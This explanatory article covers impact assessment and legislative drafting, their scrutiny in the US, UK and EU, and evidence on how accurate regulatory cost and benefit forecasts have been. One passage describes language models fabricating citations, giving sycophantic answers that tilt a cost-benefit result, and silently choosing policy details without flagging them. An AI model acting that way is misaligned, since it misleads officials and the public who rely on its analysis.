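# Risks of delegating regulatory impact assessment and legislative drafting to language models

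## What impact assessment and legislative drafting involve

An impact assessment is an official estimate of what a proposed rule or law would do, including its costs and benefits, made before it is adopted. In the United States, it is called a regulatory impact analysis. Legislative drafting is the writing of the legal text itself. Economists and policy analysts usually write the assessment, and specialist lawyers write the law. Governments have begun to give parts of both jobs to language models, which are AI systems that produce text, and often run calculations and searches, in response to written instructions (the prompt). The US Department of Transportation, for instance, has planned to have one draft its regulations.

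Governments require impact assessments partly because regulating costs the regulator little. Kingman and Vadera argue in *Taming Leviathan* (2026) that ministers face steady pressure to make rules, while the costs fall outside their departments' budgets, on businesses, consumers and public services. An assessment shows those costs to the people deciding. Most US regulatory agencies have had to analyse their most significant rules in this way since 1981.

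### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a government is considering requiring factories to fit a new filter to their chimneys. Analysts first define the problem by identifying what harm the smoke does and why the factories will not deal with it on their own. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026), which reviews assessments in the United Kingdom, lists a weak rationale among the most common reasons for a failing grade. In a July 2026 opinion on planning committees, the Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) remarked that some of the "problems" in the assessment were better understood as objectives. This mistake matters because defining the problem as "factories lack filters" leaves fitting filters as the only possible solution.

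Analysts next forecast what would happen without the rule, and measure the rule's effects against this baseline. If some factories would close anyway, the resulting drop in smoke is not a benefit of the rule. Analysts then set out the options, which should include doing nothing and measures short of regulation, such as a subsidy or better information. The committee often finds that departments have not properly explored these alternatives.

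For each option, analysts list the effects and estimate their size. Cost-benefit analysis is the part of an assessment that expresses costs and benefits in money and compares them. *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (Shrader and Mechanick, 2026) reports that US agencies sometimes take an analysis almost whole from the published literature, sometimes borrow single figures from it (such as how far demand falls when a price rises), and sometimes make their own estimates, often from data that cannot clearly separate causation from correlation. The UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023) asks departments to give money values where they can, counts of the firms or households affected where they cannot, and a description in words where they can do neither.

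Costs tend to come early and benefits late, so analysts discount: they give a sum less weight the further off it lies. Adding up the discounted effects gives the net present value:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 0, 1, …, T

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate, and T is the last year counted. If the filters cost 100 million now and prevent illness worth 12 million at the end of each year for 12 years, the undiscounted benefits total 144 million. At a rate of 3 percent, the twelfth year's benefit is worth only 8.4 million today, the benefits total about 119 million, and the rule has a net present value of about +19 million. At 7 percent, the twelfth year's benefit is worth 5.3 million, the total falls to about 95 million, and the net present value is about −5 million. Only the discount rate differs between the two calculations,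 and the net present value changes sign at a rate of roughly 6.1 percent.

Officials therefore argue about the discount rate. In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, the US government asked agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent. A 2023 revision lowered the rate to 2 percent, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. At that rate, the filters would be worth about +27 million. In 2025 the Trump administration reinstated the 2003 version. Shrader and Mechanick point out that a low rate favours policies with high initial costs that prevent long-lived harms, as many environmental rules do.

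Analysts should also test how much the result depends on each assumption by changing one at a time and recalculating. In the filter example, small changes can reverse the result. If cleaner fuel would have prevented 2 million a year in illness costs anyway, the annual benefit falls to 10 million, and the net benefit of 19 million at a 3 percent discount rate becomes a loss of about half a million. At 7 percent, raising the annual benefit from 12 million to 12.6 million eliminates the loss.

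A net total can also hide who pays and who benefits. The factories bear the 100 million cost, while their neighbours get the cleaner air. The formula also treats a pound lost by a poor household as equal to a pound gained by a rich one. The 2023 US revision allowed agencies to give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. The 2003 version gives little guidance on this.

The draft then goes to a scrutiny body, an office that reviews other departments' impact assessments, and the government publishes the assessment with the rule. Some years later, an after-the-fact evaluation may compare the rule's actual effects with what officials forecast, but often there is none. UK departments are legally required to review many regulations within five years, and Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, counted 40 such reviews overdue.

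### Who checks, and what they can block

In the United States, the agency that writes a rule also writes its impact assessment. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, requires the agency to determine, with reasons, that the rule's benefits justify its costs. A rule with an estimated economic effect of $100 million or more needs a full regulatory impact analysis. Shrader and Mechanick describe the usual sequence. The agency sends the draft rule and the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Executive Office of the President, where staff review them alongside other agencies. The agency then publishes the proposal for public comment, usually for at least 30 days, answers the comments, revises the rule and the analysis where needed, and submits both to OIRA again before issuing the final rule. Executive Order 14192, issued by President Trump in 2025,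 also requires agencies to offset the cost of new rules with savings from old ones. To calculate these costs and savings, OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* applies a 7 percent discount rate, so an ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $175 million if it starts in 2026.

An agency may not publish a significant rule while OIRA is reviewing it, and OIRA can return a draft for more work. But OIRA answers to the President, who settles its disputes with agencies, so it does not stop a rule the President wants. The courts provide the outside check by holding agencies to reasoned decision-making, the legal requirement that an agency consider the relevant evidence and explain its choice. Public comments are part of the evidence in such a case.

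In Britain, by contrast, the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) is independent but cannot block a measure. When a measure would cost or save business more than £10 million a year, the department must normally send the committee an "options assessment" before ministers collectively agree to regulate. The committee rates the assessment green (fit for purpose) or red (not fit for purpose). It judges the evidence, not the policy itself, and repeated this distinction in its February 2026 *RPC opinion Decent Homes Standard impact assessment*, which gave a red rating to the assessment behind new housing standards. After a red rating, the department can improve its assessment and resubmit it, or ask ministers for agreement anyway, provided it tells them of the committee's concerns.

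Most departments improve their assessments after first submitting them. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Why the RPC matters because independent scrutiny improves UK regulation* (2026) reports that more than 30 percent are unfit for purpose when first submitted, but its *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) reports that only 6 of the 122 examined under the current framework ended with a red rating. A green rating reflects the quality of the evidence presented and doesn't guarantee that the forecast will prove correct. Scrutiny can also come too late. The committee's *RPC statement* (2026) records that in July 2026 the environment department laid regulations on biodiversity before Parliament while the committee was still examining their assessment. The final assessment, which Parliament receives, needs a further check only for some measures with an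 annual effect on business of £100 million or more.

The Royal Statistical Society (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister in April after reports that the government might abolish the committee, but the committee was still publishing in November. At the October Budget, the government restored a central unit, the Better Regulation Executive, to oversee a 25 percent cut in the administrative burden on business, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026).

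The European Commission, which in principle has the sole right to propose EU laws, assesses its own proposals. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body within the Commission, reviews the draft assessments. The think tank Bruegel notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, also examine the assessments. For years, a proposal needed a positive opinion from the Board before the commissioners considered it, although they could make a political decision to proceed after two negative opinions.

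The Commission narrowed this check in April 2026. Only "major" new initiatives and substantial revisions now need a full assessment and a Board opinion (Verfassungsblog, 2026). "Targeted" changes, which do not significantly alter the aims of an existing law, need a lighter assessment and only a recommendation from the Board. The Commission itself decides which label applies. Civic Space Watch's *EU* reports that civil society groups also worry that broad exemptions for "urgency" will let the Commission skip assessments and consultations. A new handbook has followed, which the environmental law group ClientEarth says "weakens scrutiny" (quoted in Penfrat, December 2026). Even in a full review, the Board reads only a draft. Its favourable opinion on an optional EU-wide company law carries a notice that the final assessment may differ (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, *Impact assessment / 28th regime*,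 2026).

### From a policy to a statute

Legislative counsel are lawyers who turn a legislator's or government's policy into statutory text. Each house of the US Congress has its own office of legislative counsel, and in the UK the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel drafts the government's bills. An agency's or department's own staff and lawyers usually write the regulations made under a statute.

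Much of legislative drafting is asking questions. If a minister wants to "ban the sale of energy drinks to children", counsel will want to know how much caffeine makes an energy drink, whether a child is anyone under 16 or under 18, whether a vending machine purchase counts as a sale, and whether a shopkeeper who was shown a false identity card has committed an offence. The bill also has to name a body to enforce the ban and give it powers. Counsel search the existing law too, since an older act may already define "sale" in a way that leaves out free samples, and other acts may need amending to fit. They settle the structure and write the clauses only after this work, including the date on which the law takes effect and the treatment of stock that shops have already ordered. A single word can change a clause's legal effect, since "must" gives an inspector a duty to visit shops, while "may"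 leaves the choice to the inspector.

Writing a rule down often reveals policy decisions that nobody had noticed were missing. Counsel do not choose the policy, so they send the draft back to the policy officials, often many times.

### What a language model does with the same request

A language model produces its answer in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the prompt and the text so far. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text, including laws and official reports, and then adjust it using ratings of its answers. Current systems can also search databases, run code and work through long, multi-step tasks.

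Such a system can quickly produce an assessment of the filter rule with every heading in place. Its figure of 12 million a year may come from a study the official supplied, a search, a calculation the system ran, or only the pattern of similar documents, and the finished page may look the same in each case. The output sometimes includes a fabricated citation, a reference to a study or law that does not exist. Models also show sycophancy, a tendency to give the answer the user seems to want, which is a problem when a slightly higher benefit can change the result. Human review is the safeguard, but people are prone to automation bias, meaning they accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

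A one-line request for the energy drinks bill can likewise produce a complete bill, with an age limit, a caffeine threshold and a fine. If the official specified none of these, the model chose them, and the minister never receives the questions counsel would have sent back. An official can avoid this by telling the model to list the open questions first, but has to think to do so.

How much this matters depends on the delegation, meaning how much of the work the official lets the model do.

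| Degree of delegation | What the model does | What is left to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Corrects or shortens text that officials wrote | Research, analysis, writing and every choice of substance |
| Research | Finds and summarises studies, public comments or existing law | Weighing the material and writing the document |
| Drafting | Writes the rule, bill or assessment from instructions | Setting the policy and checking the text |
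| Analysis | Sets the baseline and assumptions and calculates the effects | Testing the results and choosing an option |
| Recommending | Compares the options and proposes a decision | Accepting or rejecting the proposal |

Officials can easily delegate more of this work than they intend. For example, an official who asks a language model only to draft an assessment, without supplying a baseline, has also delegated the analysis.

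Impact assessments had problems before language models were involved. Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to forecast lower costs or higher benefits than occur, such as habitually forecasting 12 million in benefits from the filters when the actual figure will be 10 million. Post-hoc justification is analysis produced to defend a decision already taken, as when an analyst picks the 3 percent rate because the minister has already announced the rule. Capture is the steering of an agency's decisions towards the interests it regulates and away from the public interest. A captured agency might drop the filter rule to spare the factories the expense, regardless of how the smoke affects their neighbours.

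## How often forecasts of costs and benefits have been right

Comparisons of forecasts with outcomes show that US rules have often achieved less than agencies forecast, but agencies have also overestimated the rules' costs more often than they have underestimated them. Optimism bias could explain the overestimated benefits but not the overestimated costs. Forecasts for large public building projects show the more familiar error of underestimating costs.

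### The main comparisons

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compares official cost forecasts with detailed later studies of the actual cost for 25 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. The three economists found these rules by searching the literature and asking more than 50 experts. Eighteen were US federal rules, 4 were Californian and 3 were foreign. They called a forecast accurate if the later study's figure fell within the forecast's own error range or within 25 percent of the forecast either way.

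The total cost of a pollution rule is the amount of pollution it removes multiplied by the cost of removing each unit, so Harrington and colleagues checked the forecasts of each separately. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forecast unit costs too high for three rules, too low for four and about right for four. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also showed no clear bias in its forecasts of unit costs. Both agencies still tended to overestimate total costs, because their rules reduced pollution or workers' exposure by less than they had expected.

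The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), covers 28 rules and reaches the same conclusion about total costs.

The White House Office of Management and Budget, which includes OIRA, did a similar study that also assessed forecasts of benefits. Its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005) compares forecasts with later studies for 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996, using the same 25 percent standard. The benefits are mostly physical quantities, such as lives saved or tons of pollution prevented, so the comparison does not test the money values agencies put on them.

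Resources for the Future, the research institute where Harrington and colleagues worked, commissioned a newer set of nine case studies. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) brings together these studies, which include 34 comparisons across 24 regulations.

| Study | Costs: too high / about right / too low | Benefits or effectiveness: too high / about right / too low |
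|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 25 rules | 12 / 5 / 2 (6 unclear) | 9 / 10 / 4 (2 unclear) |
| Office of Management and Budget, 47 rules | 16 / 12 / 12 (7 without data) | 19 / 18 / 2 (8 without data) |
| Morgenstern, 34 comparisons | 10 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 6 / 6 |

The abstract of the 1999 paper reports six underestimates of total cost, but the paper's results list only two; six is the number of underestimates of unit cost.

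The evidence that benefits were inflated is stronger than it appears in the table. Twelve of the budget office's 18 accurate benefit forecasts concern pesticide bans, where the benefit was measured as the amount of pesticide withdrawn, which a ban achieves by definition if it stays in force. Outside pesticides, only 6 of 26 benefit forecasts were about right, and 18 were too high. The later studies found no benefit from OSHA's rules on logging, scaffolding and electric power generation.

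The evidence of inflated costs is weaker, because much of it comes from one kind of rule, the Department of Energy's efficiency standards for household appliances. Appliance prices repeatedly turned out lower than the department had forecast. Without these standards, the budget office's sample contains 12 cost forecasts that were too high and 12 that were too low. Five of the ten cost overestimates in Morgenstern also come from appliance standards. Morgenstern warns that the study behind those five credits the standards with every improvement beyond the department's forecast, including technical advances that might have happened anyway. Another four of the ten come from a single programme of loans for sewage treatment, run by four states.

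European comparisons of forecast costs with later figures also tend to show more overestimates than underestimates. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten surveys of such comparisons and found none in which underestimates outnumbered overestimates. In a British survey of eight regulations, costs had been overestimated for five and underestimated for two. In a European Union survey, forecasts for four of five environmental laws were at least double the later figure. Dutch officials came closer, forecasting a total of slightly over €12 billion for eight environmental measures, which was only 13 percent too high. The researchers credited this accuracy to good national statistics.

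Whether a rule was better or worse value than forecast depends on errors in both its costs and its benefits. The Office of Management and Budget found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 rules, underestimated it for 14 and got it about right for 11. When it had later data on only costs or only benefits, it assumed that the other forecast had been accurate. In a stricter count of 32 of these rules, it found 15 overestimates, 9 underestimates and 8 that were about right. Harrington and colleagues had found that overestimates and underestimates of cost per unit of benefit were about equally common. The budget office said its results differed partly because it left out nine rules whose forecasts did not come from a US federal agency. Seven of those nine had turned out to be better value than forecast.

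The graders also disagreed about individual rules. After EPA banned the pesticide dinoseb, it gave peanut farmers an emergency exemption to use paraquat, which was cheaper. Harrington and colleagues counted this as a saving and judged the original cost forecast too high. The budget office judged it too low, because paraquat was less effective and nobody had estimated the lost crops. Harrington later reviewed the exercise in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) and found it only "slightly less" problematic than another federal cost study, which he called "deeply problematic".

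Even a large error may not have led to the wrong decision. Forecasters overstated the number of lives airbags would save by a factor of three or more, but airbags were still a relatively good investment in safety after researchers corrected the figure.

### Whether overestimated costs show bias

A forecaster can be unbiased and still overestimate costs most of the time. Suppose the chimney filters have a nine in ten chance of costing 80 million and a one in ten chance of costing 280 million. An unbiased forecast would be the average, 100 million, which would be too high nine times out of ten.

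Simpson, then an economist at EPA, argued that regulatory costs probably have this lopsided shape. Analysts often multiply a cost per factory by the number of factories affected. If both numbers are uncertain, there is a small chance that both are high, which would make the total very large. In Simpson's simplest example, each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their product averages 0.25 but is below that average about 60 percent of the time.

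Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the unbiased forecast is 100. Dividing that forecast by the actual cost gives either 2 or 0.67, an average of 1.33. This looks like a 33 percent overestimate, although the forecast has no bias.

Simpson proposed a different test, which fits a straight line through pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

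actual cost = α + β × forecast cost

If forecasts are unbiased, α should be 0 and β should be 1. Simpson found usable figures for only 18 rules: eight Dutch, six American, three British and one Canadian. He estimated α at −0.092 and β at 0.948, with standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.132 and 0.084. Both estimates are statistically compatible with unbiased forecasts.

They are also compatible with some bias. The usual statistical test would not reject a β of 0.8 either, which would mean that actual costs rise by only 80 pence for each extra pound forecast. The journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), cautions in its abstract that failing to reject a hypothesis with limited and noisy data is not a strong argument for accepting it. Simpson also suspected that the 18 rules had received more careful analysis than most, since good before-and-after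 figures existed for them. Even so, forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times the actual cost. Simpson concluded that the main problem may be inaccuracy, whether forecasts are too high or too low on average.

The same argument could apply to benefits, which analysts also estimate by multiplying uncertain numbers, but it would need a much more lopsided distribution to explain the budget office's results. With the distribution in Simpson's example and the 25 percent standard, about 13 of every 21 inaccurate forecasts would be too high, whereas the budget office counted 19 of 21. The choice of which rules to study could explain some of the gap, but the evidence that analysts overestimate benefits is considerably harder to dismiss than the evidence that they overestimate costs.

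The budget office noted that organisations might be expected to produce information that favours their own actions. This could explain the inflated benefits but not the cost figures. An agency trying to make its rules look good would also understate their costs, and Harrington and colleagues found no sign that EPA or OSHA did so systematically.

### Why rules and building projects go wrong in opposite directions

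Harrington and colleagues found it odd that so many people think regulatory costs are overestimated, when government projects are notorious for costing more than planned. Some of those overruns came from deliberate underestimates. Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York from the 1920s to the 1960s, is said to have routinely understated costs to win approval, then asked for more money once construction had begun and legislators were committed. A study of rail projects in eight US cities found that local officials had "grossly" overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated costs. This optimism bias about both benefits and costs helped them win federal money for rail over buses.

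Projects can also run over budget when forecasters are honest. Suppose a government compares several designs for each part of a project and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, that design is more likely than the others to have had its cost underestimated, so the finished project tends to cost more than the sum of its estimates. But a study of federal water projects found that forecasters had tended to overestimate construction costs.

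Harrington and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to who has reason to challenge a forecast. A government department and its contractors both want the project to go ahead, and neither gains from drawing attention to rising costs. The firms that an agency regulates usually do not want the rule, so they complain when its forecast cost is too low but have less reason to object when it is too high. Industry also supplies much of the cost data.

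Innovation lowers the cost of rules further. An agency often has to show that firms can comply with existing technology, so it bases its forecast on that technology, and firms then look for something cheaper. Under the US programme to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations, analysts expected chimney scrubbers to remove 80 to 85 percent of the gas, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95 percent. Power stations also found they could blend in far more low-sulphur coal than the analysts had assumed. Officials setting a limit on a chemical in cattle expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three cows.

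Such savings are more likely when a rule lets firms choose how to comply. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) drew this lesson from EPA's reassessment of its mercury rule's costs, and added that flexibility helps firms cope with unexpected developments. In the 1999 sample, regulators overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that used market incentives, such as tradable permits.

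However, innovation does not always happen. OSHA expected new smelting methods to protect workers from lead, but they were never widely adopted. More recently, EPA set targets for renewable fuels and overestimated how quickly advanced biofuels would develop. Morgenstern reports that in 2013 the price of the credits fuel companies used to comply exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400 percent. That price is an upper limit on the rule's effect on wholesale fuel prices. EPA eventually relaxed the targets. It is also unclear why innovation would cut the cost of rules so visibly but do so little to cut the cost of railways and defence projects, a question Harrington and colleagues left open.

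Some rules appear to cost less than forecast because firms did not fully comply. Spending under OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens fell far below the forecast, mainly because many firms had not complied. Harrington and colleagues classified such cases as overestimates of total cost, but noted that the benefits were also smaller. The budget office classified the coke oven forecast as an underestimate, reasoning that full compliance had proved unworkable and would have cost more than OSHA thought.

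Agencies also often soften a proposed rule after public comment, sometimes days before issuing it, and Harrington and colleagues suspected that many agencies never updated the forecast to match. In other cases, the agency had intended its figure as a maximum, so a lower outcome was no surprise.

Finally, researchers do not choose which rules to study at random. Market-based rules made up almost a third of the 1999 sample but only a tiny fraction of all regulation. The prices of tradable permits make the costs of these rules easier to observe, and economists, who carry out most of these studies, are particularly interested in them. Because market-based rules tend to cost less than forecast, including so many of them makes overestimates look more common than they are across all regulation.

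### The missing baseline

For every comparison in the table, researchers could observe what happened with the rule in force but, like the original forecasters, had to estimate what would have happened without it. Their "actual" costs and benefits are therefore estimates too.

An agency's baseline, its forecast of what would happen without a rule, can be far wrong. In 2000 OSHA issued a standard to reduce injuries from repetitive work and heavy lifting. It forecast that the number of these injuries would fall from 647,344 to 517,344 after ten years of compliance. Congress and the President repealed the standard in March 2001, before it came into force, but by 2003 the number had still fallen to 435,180. Had the standard stayed in place, anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole decline to it and concluded that OSHA had greatly underestimated its benefits.

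The figures show that injuries could fall quickly without the standard, but nobody knows how far they would have fallen with it. The figures are therefore not enough to support the Office of Management and Budget's conclusion that the standard would probably have been counterproductive.

Better studies use a comparison group. One in Morgenstern's collection examined a federal rule requiring egg farmers to control a type of salmonella found almost exclusively in eggs. The researcher compared illnesses from that type, before and after the rule, with illnesses from other types that are common in poultry and share the same risk factors. If the rule worked, illnesses from the egg type should have fallen more than the others. The study could not detect any effect, although the government had forecast a substantial benefit.

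This method requires a comparison group that is similar in every way that matters and unaffected by the rule. Factories not covered by a regulation may compete with those that are, and so gain customers and pollute more. When a rule covers a whole country at once, researchers may find no suitable group.

Even with a perfect baseline, a cost forecast can look accurate, too high or too low depending on the measure used. Harrington and colleagues give the example of a rule expected to make 100 plants each cut emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at $200,000 per plant. The forecast is therefore $20 million for a reduction of 7,500 units. Suppose there turn out to be 200 plants, each initially emitting only 50 units and spending $100,000 to reach 25. The total cost is still $20 million, as forecast, but the cost per plant is half the forecast. The cost per unit removed is higher than forecast,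 at $4,000 instead of about $2,700, because the rule has removed only 5,000 units.

These comparisons also leave out rules that agencies abandoned. If an agency drops a good rule because it overestimated the cost, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. Most comparisons cover only direct spending on compliance, not effects such as discouraged investment. They can measure how far off a forecast was, but they rarely show whether a better forecast would have changed the decision.

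### Correcting a forecast with past errors

Reference-class forecasting is a standard remedy for optimism bias in planning public projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar whose studies of large projects found cost overruns and benefit shortfalls, developed it from psychological research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster picks a class of similar completed projects and finds how far each exceeded its budget. The forecaster then decides what risk of an overrun is acceptable and raises the new estimate by the percentage that would have limited overruns to that share of the past projects.

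The base estimate for Edinburgh's tram line, before any allowance for risk, was about £255 million. Adding 40 percent to the estimate would have covered the overrun on half of comparable rail projects, and adding 57 percent would have covered it on four-fifths of them. A budget with an 80 percent chance of being enough was therefore 255 × 1.57, or about £400 million. The line opened in 2014, shorter than planned, and cost £776 million, nearly twice that budget. The uplift brought the estimate closer to the final cost but left it far too low. One project cannot discredit the method, since one in five should exceed an 80 percent budget, but this case gives little reason for confidence in it.

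The UK Treasury built a simpler version into its guidance on appraising projects. Officials start by adding a standard uplift for the type of project to the estimated capital cost. For ordinary civil engineering, such as a road, the uplift was 44 percent, so the estimate for a £100 million road starts at £144 million. Officials then reduce the uplift as they show that they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns. If they have dealt with causes that account for half of the expected overrun, the uplift falls to 22 percent and the estimate to £122 million. This method is vulnerable because the people promoting the road have an interest in declaring its risks under control.

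Applying the same uplift to regulatory costs would probably make forecasts worse, because those costs do not usually exceed the forecast. A correction based on the US record would more plausibly lower the forecast benefits. But 47 rules, ranging from pesticide bans to car bumpers, are a poor reference class for a new rule on chimney filters. Simpson also called it premature to lower cost forecasts on the existing evidence. An official or language model setting an uplift needs a record of outcomes for similar rules, which usually doesn't exist.

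### How rarely anyone checks

The Office of Management and Budget reported in 2005 that since 1981 it had reviewed 190 major rules with estimated effects of more than $100 million a year on business or on state and local government. To its knowledge, nobody had evaluated most of them after the fact. Its 47 comparisons covered less than a tenth of the major rules issued in the period, and none came from some large regulators, such as the Interior Department.

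Morgenstern still described such evaluations as uncommon in 2018, although an executive order under President Obama had promoted them. The project's organisers hoped to avoid selection bias by examining whole classes of rules, such as all limits on toxic air pollution from industry, but gave up because the data were inadequate. British departments have also fallen behind, with 40 reviews overdue.

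Agencies have little reason to check whether their forecasts were right. Harrington and colleagues pointed out that evaluations use limited resources and may produce embarrassing results, and that US agencies had no general duty to do them. Simpson observed that the best an official forecaster can hope for from an evaluation is confirmation that they did the job competently. Firms often keep their compliance costs confidential, and US rules meant to limit paperwork can slow an agency's efforts to survey them. Shrader and Mechanick warn that recent cuts to agencies' staff, data and budgets may make good economic analysis harder to produce.

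Because few assessments are evaluated afterwards, the same mistakes recur. Morgenstern found agencies still using outdated information about the pollution controls firms had already installed, which inflated their estimates of both the costs and the benefits of new rules. Such assessments can cost more than a million dollars each. The shortage of evaluations also limits how well language models can be tested as forecasters, because there are thousands of official forecasts but very few measured outcomes to check a model's answers against.

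## Whether assessments inform decisions or justify them

An assessment informs a decision if a different result could have changed what the government did. Otherwise, however accurate it is, it can only justify a decision already made. Studies of assessments and the officials who write them suggest that such justification is common in the United States and Europe, but analysis has also changed some important rules.

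An assessment can fail to inform a decision because it is late, slanted or ignored, and critics often treat these three failures as one. Suppose a minister announces the chimney filter rule and then asks for an assessment. That analysis is late, even if the analyst honestly reports that the rule loses 5 million at a 7 percent discount rate. It is also slanted if the analyst sees the loss but publishes only the gain of 19 million at 3 percent. If the analyst reported the loss months before the announcement but the minister never considered it, the analysis was timely and honest but ignored. A minister who reads the figure and goes ahead for a stated reason, such as protecting a poor neighbourhood, has overruled the analysis, which elected politicians are entitled to do.

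Dates are enough to prove that an analysis was late. Proving that it was slanted usually means redoing the calculation, and proving that it was ignored means finding out what the decision-makers read and discussed. Most research has looked only at the finished document, which is rarely enough to prove any of the three.

### What the documents leave out

The simplest test of an assessment is whether it contains what the government's own instructions require. Hahn and Dudley (2007), in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, applied this test to 74 EPA assessments of environmental rules from 1982 to 1999. They turned the instructions into 79 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the assessment gave a monetary value for at least some benefits. They didn't judge whether the figures were right.

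| Share of EPA assessments that | Reagan (27) | George H. W. Bush (24) | Clinton (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated total costs | 85% | 83% | 96% |
| Calculated net benefits | 26% | 29% | 39% |
| Calculated cost-effectiveness (cost per unit of benefit) | 56% | 42% | 52% |
| Calculated either of these | 70% | 50% | 74% |
| Stated the discount rate | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Every assessment gave a monetary value for at least some costs, but only about half gave one for any benefits. As a result, 69 percent gave no figure for net benefits. Some benefits are hard to value, but this explains only part of the gap. Of the 39 assessments that gave monetary values for both some costs and some benefits, 16 never compared them. Two others counted the lives a rule would save without giving them a monetary value, although economists have studied that value extensively.

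The missing alternatives are better evidence of how EPA used the analysis. Fourteen of the 74 assessments examined no alternative to the proposed rule, although presidential orders required it. Among the 60 that considered one and put some of the chosen rule's costs in money, 11 gave no money figure for the alternative's costs. Among the 37 that considered one and valued some of the chosen rule's benefits, 13 did not value the alternative's. An assessment that measures only one option cannot have helped anyone choose between options, unless officials compared them elsewhere.

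The analysis of alternatives also became less thorough. The share of assessments that considered an alternative standard, such as a stricter or looser version of the rule, fell from 85 percent under Reagan to 74 percent under Clinton. The share that quantified the benefits of alternatives fell from 59 to 35 percent. Other items improved, and Hahn and Dudley found no clear trend in overall quality. One explanation they offer is that the political appointees who run agencies are rewarded for issuing rules and have little to gain from studying them.

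Europe's record looks somewhat better. The EU has required assessments of major initiatives since 2002, and *A Statistical Analysis of the Quality of Impact Assessment* (Renda, Cecot and Hahn, 2007) was the first statistical analysis of their quality. *An evaluation of the quality of impact assessment in the European Union* (Cecot, Hahn and colleagues, 2008) found that newer EU assessments contained more economic information than older ones, but still lacked important items. Quality rose with the expected cost of the proposal, and assessments of the most expensive proposals were about as good as American ones.

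Fritsch, Radaelli and colleagues (2012) scored 477 British and 251 Commission assessments from 2005 to 2010, the largest European sample, in *Regulatory Quality in the European Commission and the UK*. They found that quality had improved steadily and concluded that assessment was "not merely a perfunctory activity". They thought officials had learned from experience and scrutiny had helped. Officials may also have learned what a scrutiny body looks for, which would raise the scores whether or not it improved the decisions.

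The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, tried to score whether agencies used their analyses as well as what the analyses contained. In *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, the economists Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin rated every economically significant rule that US agencies proposed that year against 12 criteria. They included rules on how the government spends money, which earlier studies had mostly left out. One criterion was whether the agency showed any sign of using the analysis in its decision. This comes closer to testing whether assessments inform decisions, but an agency that decided first can still write that the analysis guided it.

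Public auditors have also studied how officials use assessments. The UK's National Audit Office examined samples of assessments in the 2000s and distinguished those officials had completed as a formality from those used to challenge the policy while it was still being developed. In a 2010 audit, the European Court of Auditors concluded that assessments had helped the Commission prepare its proposals, but also found that nobody updated them as the proposals changed.

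The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) notes that the European Parliament no longer assesses its own substantial amendments and that the Council has never done so. The Commission warns that without such work the analysis of a law becomes incomplete and possibly misleading. Even a thorough, timely assessment can therefore describe a different law from the one the Parliament and Council adopt.

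### What a score can hide

An assessment can score well even when its analysis is bad. Hahn and Dudley point out that EPA's assessment of its ozone standards scored very well. Yet critics had found its cost estimates unsupported, and it ignored that ozone also blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. In principle, an assessment could get full marks with every number wrong. It could also earn credit for considering alternatives that nobody would choose, and Hahn and Dudley say that agencies often overlook cheaper, more flexible options.

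A low score is better evidence, since the questions are basic, but it can also be unfair. The benefit of a rule that makes factories disclose the chemicals they release, for example, is that the public knows more. An assessment of such a rule will score badly even if the agency has done everything possible to measure that benefit. Researchers also do not fully agree on what they are measuring. *Assessing the quality of European impact assessments* (2024) describes confusion over what counts as a "good-quality" assessment, which arises because institutions use impact assessments in different ways.

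In *Grading the Government* (2003), the law professor Richard Parker attacked another kind of scorecard, which adds up the forecast costs and benefits of many rules and judges regulation by the results. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, lists three such scorecards. One put the cost of regulation at up to $72 billion per life saved, and another, by Hahn, found that over half of major rules since 1981 failed a cost-benefit test. Parker objected that these scorecards treat forecasts as measurements and count benefits as zero if nobody has estimated their monetary value. By that method, a rule that protects a river automatically fails if the agency has estimated the cost of the treatment plant but not the monetary value of the fish.

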